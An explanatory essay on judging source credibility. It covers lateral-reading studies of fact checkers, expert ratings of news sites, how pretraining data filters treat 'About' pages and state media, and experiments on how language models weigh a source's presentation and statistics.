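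One fact checker spent six seconds on the article before she opened the "About" page. She followed its link to the institute's own website and called the description there "profoundly not helpful". About half a minute into the task, she searched for the institute's name. She passed over the first four results and chose an entry on SourceWatch, which listed the institute as one of several front groups set up by a public relations firm. The entry quoted a *New York Times* reporter who had visited the institute and seen no evidence of an office. To verify this, she found the reporter's account in the National Public Radio story that the entry cited. The whole process took a little over two minutes.

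Every fact checker traced the site to Berman, in 3 minutes 25 seconds on average. Six of the 10 historians did so in about 6 minutes, and 40% of the students in about 7. Most of the historians and students had help, because after five minutes the researchers told anyone who hadn't reached the institute's website that somebody else was paying for minimumwage.com, and gave them three more minutes to find out who.

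Leaving the site did not always lead to independent sources. One historian put a space in the site's name when she searched for it, and got a full page of results from the organization she was trying to investigate. A language model with a search tool could make the same kind of mistake and read several versions of one publisher's description of itself.

In a third task, participants had to find out who paid for a lawsuit over teacher tenure in California. The students were the fastest, at 1 minute 42 seconds, compared with 2 minutes 8 seconds for the fact checkers. But they often relied on doubtful sources, and averaged 2.3 points out of 4, compared with 3.6 for the fact checkers. One student took the funder's name, which was correct, from a partisan site run by a teachers' federation without trying to confirm it.

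Larger groups did worse on minimumwage.com. In a 2018 article in the education magazine Kappan, Breakstone, McGrew and colleagues reported that only 5% of 197 undergraduates identified Berman and Company, although they could search anywhere on the web. Among 95 high school students in an advanced history course, 10% did. One student's answer relied on the impartiality claim: "It is nonpartisan, so it isn't biased toward a certain political view."

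The magazine article also applied the CRAAP test to the site. The test is a 25-item checklist that many libraries recommend for judging sources by their currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. The site did very well. It was up to date and free of spelling mistakes, gave a street address and telephone number, and linked to university research. Readers could have checked the contact details, but an ordinary check would have confirmed only that the phone number worked, and would not have revealed the important fact that the site had left out.

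The International Life Sciences Institute is a similar case. Andrews (2022), in *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online*, reports that it describes itself as a nonprofit that provides "science that improves health", but that large food corporations back it and it has long fought regulation. Education Week (2023) adds that the candy maker Mars left the group because it didn't want to take part in "advocacy-led studies", and that Coca-Cola left in 2021. A reader might not learn from the institute's website that Mars had left.

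### Teaching people to leave the site

*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) tested whether schools could teach the fact checkers' method. Over three months, 271 high school students in one urban district had six lessons on it as part of their government course. Another 228 took the course as usual.

One lesson plan from Wineburg and colleagues compares two sources. The Against Malaria Foundation has a plain website with a .com address and a prominent request for donations, but outside sources show that it is a well-respected charity. Joseph Mercola, a doctor, described himself on Twitter as the founder of the "#1 natural health site", but US regulators had warned him and his company three times about illegal claims for their products. The source with the more impressive self-description was the worse one, but the researchers chose the pair to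 make that point, so it isn't evidence that the pattern is common.

*What Fact-Checkers Know About Media Literacy—and Students Should, Too* (Edutopia, 2022) reports that students who took the lessons improved their test scores by 71%, compared with 25% for the others. They still earned only half of the possible points. On several tasks, such as judging a climate website funded by fossil fuel companies, the right answer was to be doubtful, so students who had merely become more suspicious of everything would have gained points. Other tasks asked students to choose the better of two sources, which general suspicion wouldn't help them do.

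The method seems to work elsewhere too, though not everywhere. Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025), in *Judging a text by its author*, pooled 64 controlled studies of lessons in judging sources. Lessons in lateral reading raised results by 0.55 standard deviations on average, enough to move a typical student to about the 71st percentile. The average for all kinds of lessons was 0.42. But results varied so much that a new study of lateral reading could plausibly find anything from a modest loss (−0.34) to a very large gain (1.44). Across all methods, lessons changed how people searched (0.51) more than they improved judgments of credibility (0.29).

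### What the reading studies leave out

These studies show that intelligent people often believe a misleading self-description, and that a short search can correct the mistake. The researchers chose the deceptive sites on purpose, so the studies can't show how common such descriptions are among reliable and unreliable sites.

Joel Breakstone, one of the researchers, told Andrews that every policy issue has many websites that "claim to offer objective, unbiased information" and often have corporate sponsors. This may well be true, but it would justify penalizing sites for making the claim only if other sites on the same issues had corporate sponsors less often.

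The scoring also rewarded participants for finding out who was behind minimumwage.com, not for finding errors in the article. A lobbying firm's involvement is a good reason to check what the article says about Danish wages and prices, but it doesn't prove that any of it is wrong.

People who judge sites disagree about what a self-description is worth. In *Reliability Criteria for News Websites*, Heuer and Glassman (2024) had 20 journalists and 23 members of a German state parliament assess live news sites, with the politicians standing in for ordinary readers of all political views. Fifteen journalists and 12 politicians used the site's description of itself. Some of the politicians became more suspicious when a site called itself "independent media" or insisted that it was telling the truth. The journalists mostly read the description for the site's mission, owners and editorial process,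 and only three asked whether it was true. One journalist expected it to include a commitment to objectivity. The same sentence can therefore reassure one careful reader and put off another, and neither has figures to show who is right.

The six criteria that Heuer and Glassman consider hard to manipulate include a site's authors, sources and reputation, but not its self-description.

### How experts score news sites

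To find the two rates, researchers must first decide which sites are reliable. They can't check every article, so they usually rely on experts who rate whole sites.

NewsGuard's rating system is one of the most widely used. *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts* (2022) lists its nine criteria, which total 100 points. Five of them, worth 75 points, cover how a site handles news, such as not repeatedly publishing false content (22 points) and correcting errors (12.5). The other four, worth 25 points, cover whether a site discloses its owners and funding, labels advertisements, reveals who is in charge and names its writers.

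Sites get no partial credit on a criterion and need 60 points to pass. In theory, a site could repeatedly publish false content and gather information irresponsibly, losing 40 points, and still pass by meeting the other seven criteria. That combination must be rare, but it shows why the total is a poor measure for testing "About" pages. Disclosures themselves earn points, so sites with full disclosures would score higher on average even if they were no more accurate. A fair test would use only the 75 points for handling news.

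Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of expert ratings covering 11,520 web domains. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. These are some of the ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Site | NewsGuard | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Panel of fact checkers | Combined score |
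|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| *Chicago Tribune* | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Common Dreams | not published | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Fox News | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

The raters agree more on the order of the sites than on their scores. With a cutoff of 0.60, Fox News would pass on Ad Fontes Media's scores and fail on the other three raters' scores, while the *Chicago Tribune* would fail only on the fact checkers' scores. Scores for Common Dreams, a progressive news site, range from 0.03 to 0.75. A study that divided sites into "reliable" and "unreliable" at a fixed score would therefore group them differently depending on which rater it used.

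Lin and colleagues combined the ratings in two steps. Most raters had covered only a fraction of the sites, and the panel of fact checkers only 60, so the researchers first estimated each missing rating from the existing ones. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of ratings that captures the most variation between sites. This score accounted for 68% of the variation. The published version leaves out NewsGuard's ratings because of the company's terms, though including them made little difference.

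Combining ratings reduces the effect of one rater's peculiarities, but Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by all the raters would remain in the score. Raters may share a political outlook or know the same reputations. Some of the ratings measure how unbiased a site is as well as how reliable it is, so the combined score doesn't measure only how often a site is right. Each site also gets one score for everything it publishes, whatever the topic.

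### When the rater claims to be neutral

Organizations that rate websites also claim to be impartial. NewsGuard calls itself "a strictly nonpartisan organization" and says its investors and leaders come from across the political spectrum. Its ratings are open to dispute, so NewsGuard is a useful test of how far outside evidence can support such a claim.

In the table, NewsGuard gives the *New York Times* a perfect score and the two right-leaning sites, Fox News and Breitbart, little more than half, which a critic could see as bias against the right. Other raters put the three in the same order, which makes a slant peculiar to NewsGuard less likely but doesn't rule out one that the raters share. However, the fact checkers scored left-leaning Common Dreams lower than Breitbart, which would be odd if they were simply marking down the right.

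Pratelli and Petrocchi (2022), in *A Structured Analysis of Journalistic Evaluations for News Source Reliability*, compared NewsGuard with the Global Disinformation Index, another rating organization, on 31 Italian news outlets. Both passed 20 outlets and both failed four. The other seven passed with NewsGuard and failed with the Index. That is 77% agreement, which sounds better than it is. NewsGuard passed 27 of the 31 and the Index 20, and two raters who handed out that many passes at random would agree about 61% of the time. (Pratelli and Petrocchi had also worked on the Index's Italian ratings themselves, so they weren't outsiders to the comparison.)

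The two organizations largely agreed about the articles, such as whether headlines matched the text or the language was sensational, but differed on whether an outlet had published statements about its editorial independence, funding and ownership. This is surprising, since a statement is either on the site or not. Pratelli and Petrocchi suspect that the disagreement came from how each organization's staff did the rating. People counting impartiality claims would probably disagree in the same way.

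None of this establishes whether NewsGuard is nonpartisan. A better test would be to have people of different political views check a random sample of articles for errors, with the publishers' names removed, and then compare their findings with NewsGuard's scores.

At least one combined score gives raters some credit for saying they are neutral. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* averages published ratings for 24,118 domains. To be included, a list of ratings must meet three of five conditions, one of which is that the rater has explicitly committed to nonpartisanship and no available evidence shows it has broken that commitment. This condition is reasonable, and meeting it alone isn't enough for inclusion, but using the scores to test websites' impartiality claims still means relying partly on raters' claims about themselves.

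### The nearest existing measurement

The study closest to the missing measurement is small. In *Post-Truth and Trust in Journalism*, Träsel, Lisboa and Vinciprova (2019) examined 23 publishers of political content with very large Facebook audiences in Brazil. They looked for the credibility indicators of the Trust Project, an international group of news companies that wants readers and search engines to recognize good journalism by its visible features. They concluded that the features of websites and articles could not distinguish quality journalism from "pseudo-journalism", their term for fraudulent text that imitates news.

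This is only weak evidence for ignoring how a site presents itself. The indicators cover much more than impartiality claims, and 23 publishers are too few to reveal a moderate difference. For example, if 8 of 12 real news outlets and 5 of 11 imitators claimed to be impartial, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.5, but chance could easily produce a gap that large.

### How to measure the likelihood ratio

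A direct measurement looks feasible because most of the material already exists. Researchers could sample rated sites from one of the combined lists and find each site's "About" page. Some pages could come from AboutMe, Lucy and colleagues' collection of website self-descriptions, and others from web archives. Each page should date from before the articles used to judge the site, because publishers can edit a page after a bad rating.

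At least two people would then code each page without knowing the site's name or score. They would record whether the page claims impartiality, declares a slant or does neither, and separately note any checkable commitments, such as a named funder. They would also have to distinguish sites whose "About" page makes no claim from sites without an "About" page. Publishers that must be impartial by law or charter need their own category.

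The sample should include about 1,000 sites. Suppose that *a* of *m* reliable sites and *b* of *n* unreliable ones make the claim. Then:

likelihood ratio = (*a* ÷ *m*) ÷ (*b* ÷ *n*)

*s*² = 1/*a* − 1/*m* + 1/*b* − 1/*n*

To get a 95% range, the researchers would divide the ratio by *e* to the power 1.96*s* for the lower end and multiply it by the same number for the upper end. If 250 of 500 reliable sites and 200 of 500 unreliable ones made the claim, the ratio would be 1.25, with a range from 1.09 to 1.44. With a tenth as many sites and the same percentages, the range would be 0.81 to 1.94, so the claim could be a sign of unreliability, a sign of reliability or neither.

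Those ranges assume that each site chose its wording independently, but a network such as Metric Media could fill the whole sample with one owner's stock text. The researchers should therefore calculate the ratio twice, first counting every site, then counting each owner once. The first figure is the relevant one for a model that reads random web pages, while the second describes publishers in general.

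The ratio also has to be separate for each type of site. In this invented sample, the claim tells a reader nothing about either local or political sites:

| Type of site | Reliable sites making the claim | Unreliable sites making the claim | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local news | 120 of 400 (30%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 1.0 |
| Political news | 70 of 100 (70%) | 280 of 400 (70%) | 1.0 |
| All | 190 of 500 (38%) | 310 of 500 (62%) | 0.61 |

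The combined figure of 0.61 appears only because political sites in this sample are less reliable and also claim impartiality more often, so it isn't evidence that the claim itself is a warning sign.

The last step is to find out whether the claim adds anything to a site's track record. Researchers could compare sites with similar records, or estimate everything together with a regression:

log odds that a site is reliable = *A* + *B* × claim + *C* × record + *D* × type

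The claim counts as 1 if the site makes it and 0 if not, so *e* to the power *B* is the odds of being reliable for a site with the claim, divided by the odds for a similar site without it. In the sample with a ratio of 1.25, the odds would be 250 to 200 with the claim and 250 to 300 without it, which gives 1.5. If this figure fell to about 1 once the record was included, the record would screen off the claim. The record must come from earlier articles than the ones used to judge reliability. Otherwise the same errors would count twice, and the claim would look redundant even if it weren't.

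The same data could test whether only checkable details deserve credit. Researchers would calculate the ratio for a named funder or a corrections policy instead of the impartiality claim, and see whether it was further from 1. They would need to do this twice, first for all pages that state such a detail and then for only those where somebody had confirmed it.

Even a careful study of this kind would mainly cover sites that experts have rated. NewsGuard concentrates on the sources that get most of the public's attention, and raters of news sites may never look at a policy site like minimumwage.com. A model would need the ratio most for small or new sites, because it has the least other evidence about them. To include those sites, researchers would have to randomly sample unrated sites and check the articles themselves.

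## What data filters reward

A small, unrated site can influence a model during pretraining only if its pages get past the developer's quality filter. Most filters evaluate only a page's text, not who published it, so they can favor or suppress sites that claim to be impartial even if developers don't intend it.

The simplest filters are fixed rules. Lucy and colleagues rebuilt a set of 19 rules that DeepMind wrote for its Gopher model. These drop pages that are very short, repeat themselves or contain too many symbols, and check for common English words such as "the" and "that". Another kind of filter uses a small language model trained on Wikipedia and keeps the pages whose wording that model predicts well. Fluent nonsense scores well on such a filter, as Idahl, Droste and colleagues point out in *propella-1* (2026).

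### How a classifier scores a page

A classifier learns from examples instead. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the classifier OpenAI used for GPT-3. Their positive examples were 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Their negative examples were 240 million words from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages of every kind.

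The classifier learned a weight for each word or short phrase, positive if it suggested the reference collections and negative if it suggested the ordinary web. To score a new page, it adds up the weights of the words and phrases on the page and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the page came from the reference collections. It classified 91.7% of the test documents correctly. A developer can keep only the highest-scoring pages, such as the top 10%, or sample pages by score.

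Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show what such a score measures. If the classifier is as good as it can be and saw equal numbers of positive and negative examples, then:

score = ratio ÷ (1 + ratio)

The likelihood ratio is how likely the page's text is in the reference collection divided by how likely it is on the ordinary web. A page with a ratio of 3 scores 0.75. The ratio measures how closely the page resembles the reference collection, not how reliable it is.

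Suppose an impartiality claim such as "without political bias" appears on 1 in 100,000 reference pages and 4 in 100,000 ordinary ones. Because the phrase is four times as common on ordinary pages, it would tend to lower a page's score, however reliable the site was. Those frequencies are plausible if the reference collection is Wikipedia, because encyclopedia articles rarely contain such claims. If the reference collection were newspapers' own websites, the same phrase might raise the score. Both effects are inferences from how the classifier works, and either could occur without anyone having measured reliability.

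Nait Saada and colleagues also trained small models on increasingly strict selections. The models generally did better on school science questions, but with most reference collections they eventually got worse at predicting the reference collection itself. This happens because the filter selects text that is unlike the ordinary web, and that text matches only part of the reference collection. The researchers conclude that "quality" in this sense is close to similarity of style or subject.

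### Newer filters

Many developers now use a language model's ratings instead of a reference collection. For FineWeb-Edu, an open training collection from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 rated the educational value of sample pages. A much smaller classifier learned to predict these ratings, using little enough compute to score the whole collection. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes the same method for Portuguese, with 700,000 rated documents.

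Other developers have kept the reference collection but changed what goes into it. *DataComp-LM* (DCLM, 2024) tested several sources of positive examples. The version that became popular uses AI-generated instructions and highly rated posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. According to *Gaperon* (2025), this choice will bring in more pages that resemble the tests used to compare models. *MiniCPM4* (2025) chose positive examples by training on candidates and keeping those that most improved the model, so "quality" in its filter means usefulness for training. This may favor accurate text on science, since the tests have right answers, but it would have little effect on whether a false story about one county's ballots is kept.

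Developers have also moved away from a single cutoff. *Olmo 3* (2025) sorts documents into 24 topics and then into 20 quality tiers within each topic, so a politics page is ranked only against other politics pages. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) adopts Olmo 3's method of repeating documents from some tiers more often than others.

*Edu-QuRating* (2026) comes closer to filtering for truth. A 4-billion-parameter model rated 322 million documents on factual accuracy, engagement and teaching structure, and the filter kept the 16% that scored above the median on all three. If the ratings were unrelated, 12.5% would have passed, and if they ranked documents identically, 50% would have. The accuracy rating therefore probably reflects more than a general impression of how well a page teaches. But the model rated each document from its text alone, in passages of 512 tokens. It might catch a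 wrong date for a famous battle but would have little chance of catching an invented rejection rate for absentee ballots.

### What AboutMe found

Lucy and colleagues carried out the main study of filters and self-description. They found 10.3 million websites with an "About" page in Common Crawl, grouped the sites using those pages, and then ran ten filters on one random page from each site.

A clustering program sorted the sites into 50 topics by the words on their "About" pages. Other programs identified whether each site belonged to a person or an organization, what occupations its owner mentioned, and which country it named most often. Lucy and colleagues then simulated two policies for the filters that score pages. One kept only the top-scoring 10% of pages, and the other removed only the bottom 10%. A topic that a filter neither favored nor disfavored would have a rate of about 10%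 in both columns.

| Reference collection | Topic kept most often | Topic removed most often |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | News and media (27%) | Homes (21%) |
| Pages linked from Reddit | News and media (32%) | Real estate (20%) |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | News and media (28%) | Personal blogs (21%) |
| Wikipedia | Research and universities (26%) | Cleaning services (22%) |

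Occupations followed a similar pattern. The first filter in the table kept 38% of pages from news correspondents' sites under the strict policy, and removed 33% of pages from home inspectors' sites under the lenient one. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score slightly lower. Individuals did better than organizations, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organizations can pay for editing. The Gopher rules, for example, removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organizations'.

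The Gopher rules also removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe. One of the filters meant to keep only English text was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of these pages contained another language alongside English, but the filters also misclassified English text that included foreign names.

The study used self-descriptions to see whom the filters affect, but didn't test whether the descriptions were true. A site counted as news and media if the words on its "About" page resembled those of other sites in that group. A Metric Media site would probably qualify as easily as a real local newspaper. The high rates for news therefore don't show that the filters favor accurate reporting.

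### Reliable and unreliable outlets

Gururangan and colleagues used their copy of the GPT-3 filter to score about 9,900 articles from popular news outlets with high factual reliability and about 7,700 from popular outlets with low factual reliability, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. The scores of the two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.085).

The study was large, so a small sample doesn't explain this result. The test looks for the cutoff at which the two groups differ most in the share of articles below it. With samples of this size, a p-value of 0.085 corresponds to a gap of about 2 percentage points. If a cutoff admitted 50% of the articles from reliable outlets, it would admit between 48% and 52% of those from unreliable ones. The likelihood ratio for passing the filter would then be between 0.96 and 1.04, so passing would be almost no evidence either way. The ratio could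 be further from 1 at a very strict cutoff, since admitting 4% of one group and 2% of the other would give a ratio of 2.

The reference collections probably explain much of this. The most common sources in the pages linked from Reddit were large news organizations such as the BBC and *The Guardian*, so the classifier learned to recognize news writing, which unreliable outlets also produce. The result covers only popular outlets and may not hold for newer filters, which look for other things.

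### Does neutral-sounding text score higher?

The GPT-3 filter seems to favor an impersonal style. Gururangan and colleagues used it to score 10,000 opinion articles from American high school newspapers and estimated the effect of each feature with the others held constant. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered an article's score by 5 percentage points, and doubling its length raised the score by 9. Subject mattered more, with articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring 35 points higher than articles about food.

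The filter's scores were only weakly related to writing quality. On 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, their correlation with the examiners' grades was 0.12. The essay question made far more difference. Essays about advertising scored much higher than essays about traveling in a group, which tended to include personal stories.

The best evidence on newer filters comes from *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025), which sorted 200 billion tokens of web text into 24 formats. It then selected the best 30 billion tokens twice, once by FineWeb-Edu's scores and once by DCLM's. The table gives some formats' shares of the text.

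| Format | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu's filter | After DCLM's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Organizations' news and press releases | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Organizations' "About" pages | 1.7% | 1.4% | 0.3% |

Wettig and colleagues define a knowledge article as one written in an objective and neutral style and published by a reputable source or on a moderated platform such as Wikipedia. Both filters greatly increased the share of such articles. But the definition combines tone with trustworthiness, so we can't tell from the figures whether the filters respond to tone, trustworthiness, or something else, such as the subject. DCLM's filter also increased the share of comment sections, which are seldom neutral, so a neutral tone clearly isn't necessary for a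 page to get through, though it may help.

Even detailed ratings can reflect a document's tone rather than its independence. Idahl and colleagues trained models to rate documents on 18 properties, none of which records who published a document or whether it is true. One property is "commercial bias", and the raters' instructions list objective or promotional language among the signs to look for. A calm article about wages on minimumwage.com might get a good rating, since nothing in its text would reveal the public relations firm behind it.

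Researchers could separate the effects of tone and accuracy by writing four versions of the same article (neutral and true, neutral and false, partisan and true, partisan and false) and running them through each filter. Adding an impartiality claim to half of the copies would show whether the filters also respond to the claim.

### State propaganda in training collections

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a large collection of filtered web pages, for pages from state media. They counted independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, along with outlets that governments control. Among English state media pages, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

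This shift came mostly from a fall in independent pages rather than a flood of propaganda. State media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages over the same period. Multiplying the figures shows that controlled outlets grew only from about 0.14% to 0.18% of all pages, while independent ones fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change since 2024 to publishers blocking web crawlers from copying their pages, which independent outlets did far more often.

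The figures depend on which outlets count as controlled. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year. Those labels count Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster, as controlled, though it had counted as independent until then. With labels from 2022, the share rises from 33% to 82%. Controlled outlets can also publish accurate articles, so none of these figures measures falsehood.

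If independent broadcasters' pages disappear, impartiality claims in the training data could still become weaker evidence of impartiality, even if no publisher changes the text on its site. Many of these broadcasters have a duty to be impartial, so a larger share of the remaining claims would come from publishers without one.

State media make up much more of the text in some smaller languages. They account for 17.8% of Uyghur pages, and controlled outlets account for about 10%. Li and colleagues didn't report how many state media pages the filters removed, so their figures can't show whether the filters favored these pages or merely failed to remove them.

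Counting pages by outlet also misses propaganda that other sites republish. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* compares five-word sequences in the Chinese part of CulturaX, another open collection, with articles that the state scripted or published in an official study app. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, were similar enough to count as matches. The share reached 24% among documents that mentioned certain Communist Party meetings. A low overall share can hide a high share on the topics where a government most wants to influence readers. Some matches may be independent articles that quote official statements at length, because the method detects shared wording, not authorship.

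*State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), which reports the same project's main results, found that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than in English. Training data could explain the difference, although developers may also adjust how their models answer in each language.

Developers can deliberately filter out propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes extra filtering of Russian-language text, including by topic, on the grounds that Russian law suppresses views that contradict the state's. Such a filter accounts for the conditions under which people wrote the text, which a style classifier does not. But it may also remove accurate Russian pages on the same topics.

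### Removing boilerplate

Existing steps already delete many impartiality claims before training. The first is text extraction, in which a program takes the main text from a web page and discards menus, footers and similar material. DataComp-LM compares two such programs and finds that trafilatura is more aggressive than resiliparse in removing text that recurs across a site. The choice of program could therefore determine whether a slogan such as "independent, unbiased news" at the foot of every article is kept. This matters because such a slogan is one of the few impartiality claims that a model would process together with the article.

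The next step is deduplication, which removes identical or nearly identical documents. It could reduce a network's thousand copies of one "About" page to one, so that one owner's wording wouldn't dominate the training data. But the copying is useful evidence, because a thousand supposedly local newspapers with the same self-description probably have the same owner. A developer could preserve that evidence by recording the number of copies and the sites they came from. In practice, some copies remain. FineWeb's developers removed duplicates within each crawl of the web but not between crawls, and Li and colleagues found that full deduplication would have cut their 118 million state media articles to 58 million.

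Quality filters then remove most of the remaining text. Wettig and colleagues kept 15% of their text overall, but the shares in the table imply that FineWeb-Edu's filter kept about 12% of the text on organizations' "About" pages and DCLM's kept about 3%.

"About" pages contain more than impartiality claims, and careful readers found useful leads on those of minimumwage.com and the American College of Pediatricians. A model can learn who owns Reuters from many other documents, but a small site's "About" page may be the only document that names its owner or funder. Keeping such pages would take little space. Those in AboutMe average about 300 words and total 3.1 billion words, while the English part of FineWeb contains over 15 trillion tokens.

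It is unclear whether losing organizations' "About" pages lowers a model's test scores. Wettig and colleagues used hundreds of very small models to predict the best mixture of page formats. The predicted share of "About" pages was 2.5% for a test of broad knowledge, compared with 1.7% in the original data, but 0.9% for that test and one of everyday reasoning combined. They warn that such predictions are noisy. Neither test is designed to measure whether a model knows who funds a website, so a model could lose that knowledge without its score changing.

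A more careful developer could delete only the impartiality claims and keep the names, funders and policies around them. The software would have to distinguish "independent" used as an empty claim from "independent" used in a checkable ownership rule. A model trained without any impartiality claims would also have no chance to learn how reliable they are, though it would still see them when a search tool fetched an "About" page.

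## How models respond to the way a source presents itself

A model that reads a fetched page can respond to anything in the text, including its tone, its references, its statistics and the publisher's description of itself. Researchers have tested several of these features, but no published experiment appears to test an impartiality claim on its own. The closest experiments show which kinds of presentation sway a model and suggest how to test impartiality claims directly.

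### Relevance before style

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, tested five models from 2023 on real web passages that contradicted each other. GPT-4 wrote yes-or-no questions on disputed topics, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and Google searches supplied passages on both sides. In each contest, a model read one passage that supported "yes" and one that supported "no", then answered using only those two. A passage's win rate is the share of its contests in which the model gave the answer that the passage supported. If a passage was paired with eight opposing passages, once in each order, and won 12 of the 16 contests, its win rate would be 75%.

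The researchers then edited the passages that supported "yes" and measured the change in win rate. Style edits made a passage sound more objective, added scientific references, or gave a name and phone number for a made-up author. Other edits made a passage more relevant, for example by adding an opening line that stated which question the text was about. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end of a passage. Compared with that control, the style edits mostly made no difference or lowered the win rate, while the relevance edits raised it substantially.

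The result for neutral tone is weaker than it looks, because rewriting a passage to sound objective also changes its argument. In one example, the original passage describes a landline as "probably more secure than a cell phone", while the objective version states that landlines "may offer" more secure communication. A model might follow the second version less often because it makes a weaker case. *MillStone* (2025) also says that the wording of the prompts may have strongly biased the models' answers. An impartiality claim would be easier to test on its own, because researchers could add it without changing the rest of the passage, as they did with "Thanks for reading!"

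### Statistics that can't be right

Pradhan and Goley tested a more technical kind of presentation. In each trial, a model read a workplace chat in which a senior colleague, an outside institution, an analyst and a third party estimated the same number. In one scenario, investors wanted a company's customer retention. In the others, a marketing team wanted the return on its advertising and a county health department wanted the prevalence of a disease. The researchers varied the analyst's message in six ways. When they asked the models which source was the most credible, and the analyst disagreed with everyone else, the six models chose the analyst this often:

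| Analyst's message | Example from the investment scenario | Chose the analyst (range over six models) |
|---|---|---|
| Bare estimate | 75% retention | 7–36% |
| Suitable method | 18 months of data on 2,400 accounts | 62–98% |
| Suitable method, valid statistics | The same, with a 95% confidence interval of 72–78% | 78–100% |
| Suitable method, impossible statistics | The same, with an interval of 74.97–75.03% | 76–100% |
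| Unsuitable method | Technical terms that don't fit the task | 16–64% |
| Unsuitable method with statistics | The same, with a measure of fit | 26–78% |

A short calculation shows why the narrow interval is impossible. For a retention rate of 75% among 2,400 accounts, sampling error alone gives:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 2,400) ≈ 0.017

The interval should therefore be at least about 73.3–76.7%. A margin of 0.03 percentage points would require about 8 million accounts. The errors in the other scenarios are harder to spot. The marketing analyst compares two groups of seven regions and reports a p-value of 0.00003. But there are only 3,432 ways to divide the 14 regions into those groups, so the smallest possible p-value for the test is 1 ÷ 3,432, or about 0.0003. The health analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between two measures that are too noisy to correlate above about 0.75.

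Pradhan and Goley's main measure was a reliance index running from 0 (the other sources' average) to 1 (the analyst's figure). When the analyst was alone in disagreeing, a suitable method with valid statistics raised the index by 0.445 compared with a bare estimate. Most of that increase came from describing the method. Valid statistics added a smaller amount, and impossible statistics added about 74% as much as valid ones. The impossible statistics should have added nothing, and a careful reader would probably have trusted the analyst less for reporting them.

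Technical language that didn't suit the task had barely more effect on the models' estimates than a bare claim, although it made one open model, OLMo 3.1, much more likely to call the analyst credible. The pattern held in all three scenarios, over more than a million trials, and when the researchers switched off written reasoning in the four models that allow this.

### Knowing and not using

The models could often identify the same errors when they were given the analyst's claim alone and instructed to review it. All six caught the impossible interval in at least 95% of reviews. Five caught the impossible correlation at least 75% of the time, while GPT-5.4 caught it 20% of the time. No model caught the p-value error in more than 23% of reviews. Every model also found fault with every valid claim, so these results show that a model can name the right flaw when instructed to review a claim,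 but not that it can tell a valid claim from an invalid one.

In the group chat, the three Claude models questioned the impossible interval in only 15–29% of trials in the investment scenario. Even when they did, they endorsed the analyst 48–77% of the time. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.5 called the interval "extraordinarily narrow" and then adopted the analyst's figure as the "most methodologically rigorous".

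Pradhan and Goley also examined the internal activity of two open models, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1, using probes, which are simple tests of whether that activity carries particular information. For each model, they took the difference between its average activity on messages with suitable methods and on messages with unsuitable ones. They then tested whether this difference could tell the two kinds of message apart in another scenario. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.83 for Qwen and 0.92 for OLMo. A probe for distinguishing valid statistics from impossible ones scored only 0.52 and 0.56.

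When the models processed the analyst's claim alone, probes could separate valid from impossible statistics fairly well, with scores of 0.87 and 0.88. (The researchers counted a probe that sorted every message the wrong way round as a success, since it had still found a difference.) So the models seem to encode a difference between valid and impossible statistics when the claim appears alone, but that signal fades when they have four sources to combine. It might survive in a form the probes can't detect, though a more flexible probe also found nothing.

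In another test, the researchers scrambled the words that described the analyst's method and then restored the model's normal activity one layer at a time. The scrambled words mattered a lot when the analyst was alone and hardly at all when most of the other sources agreed with the analyst. Presentation therefore has the most influence when a source has no support, which is when a model most needs to judge that source carefully. A publisher with many sites could also create that support itself, because *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that repeated evidence can influence a model's answer even when the repetitions only paraphrase one another.

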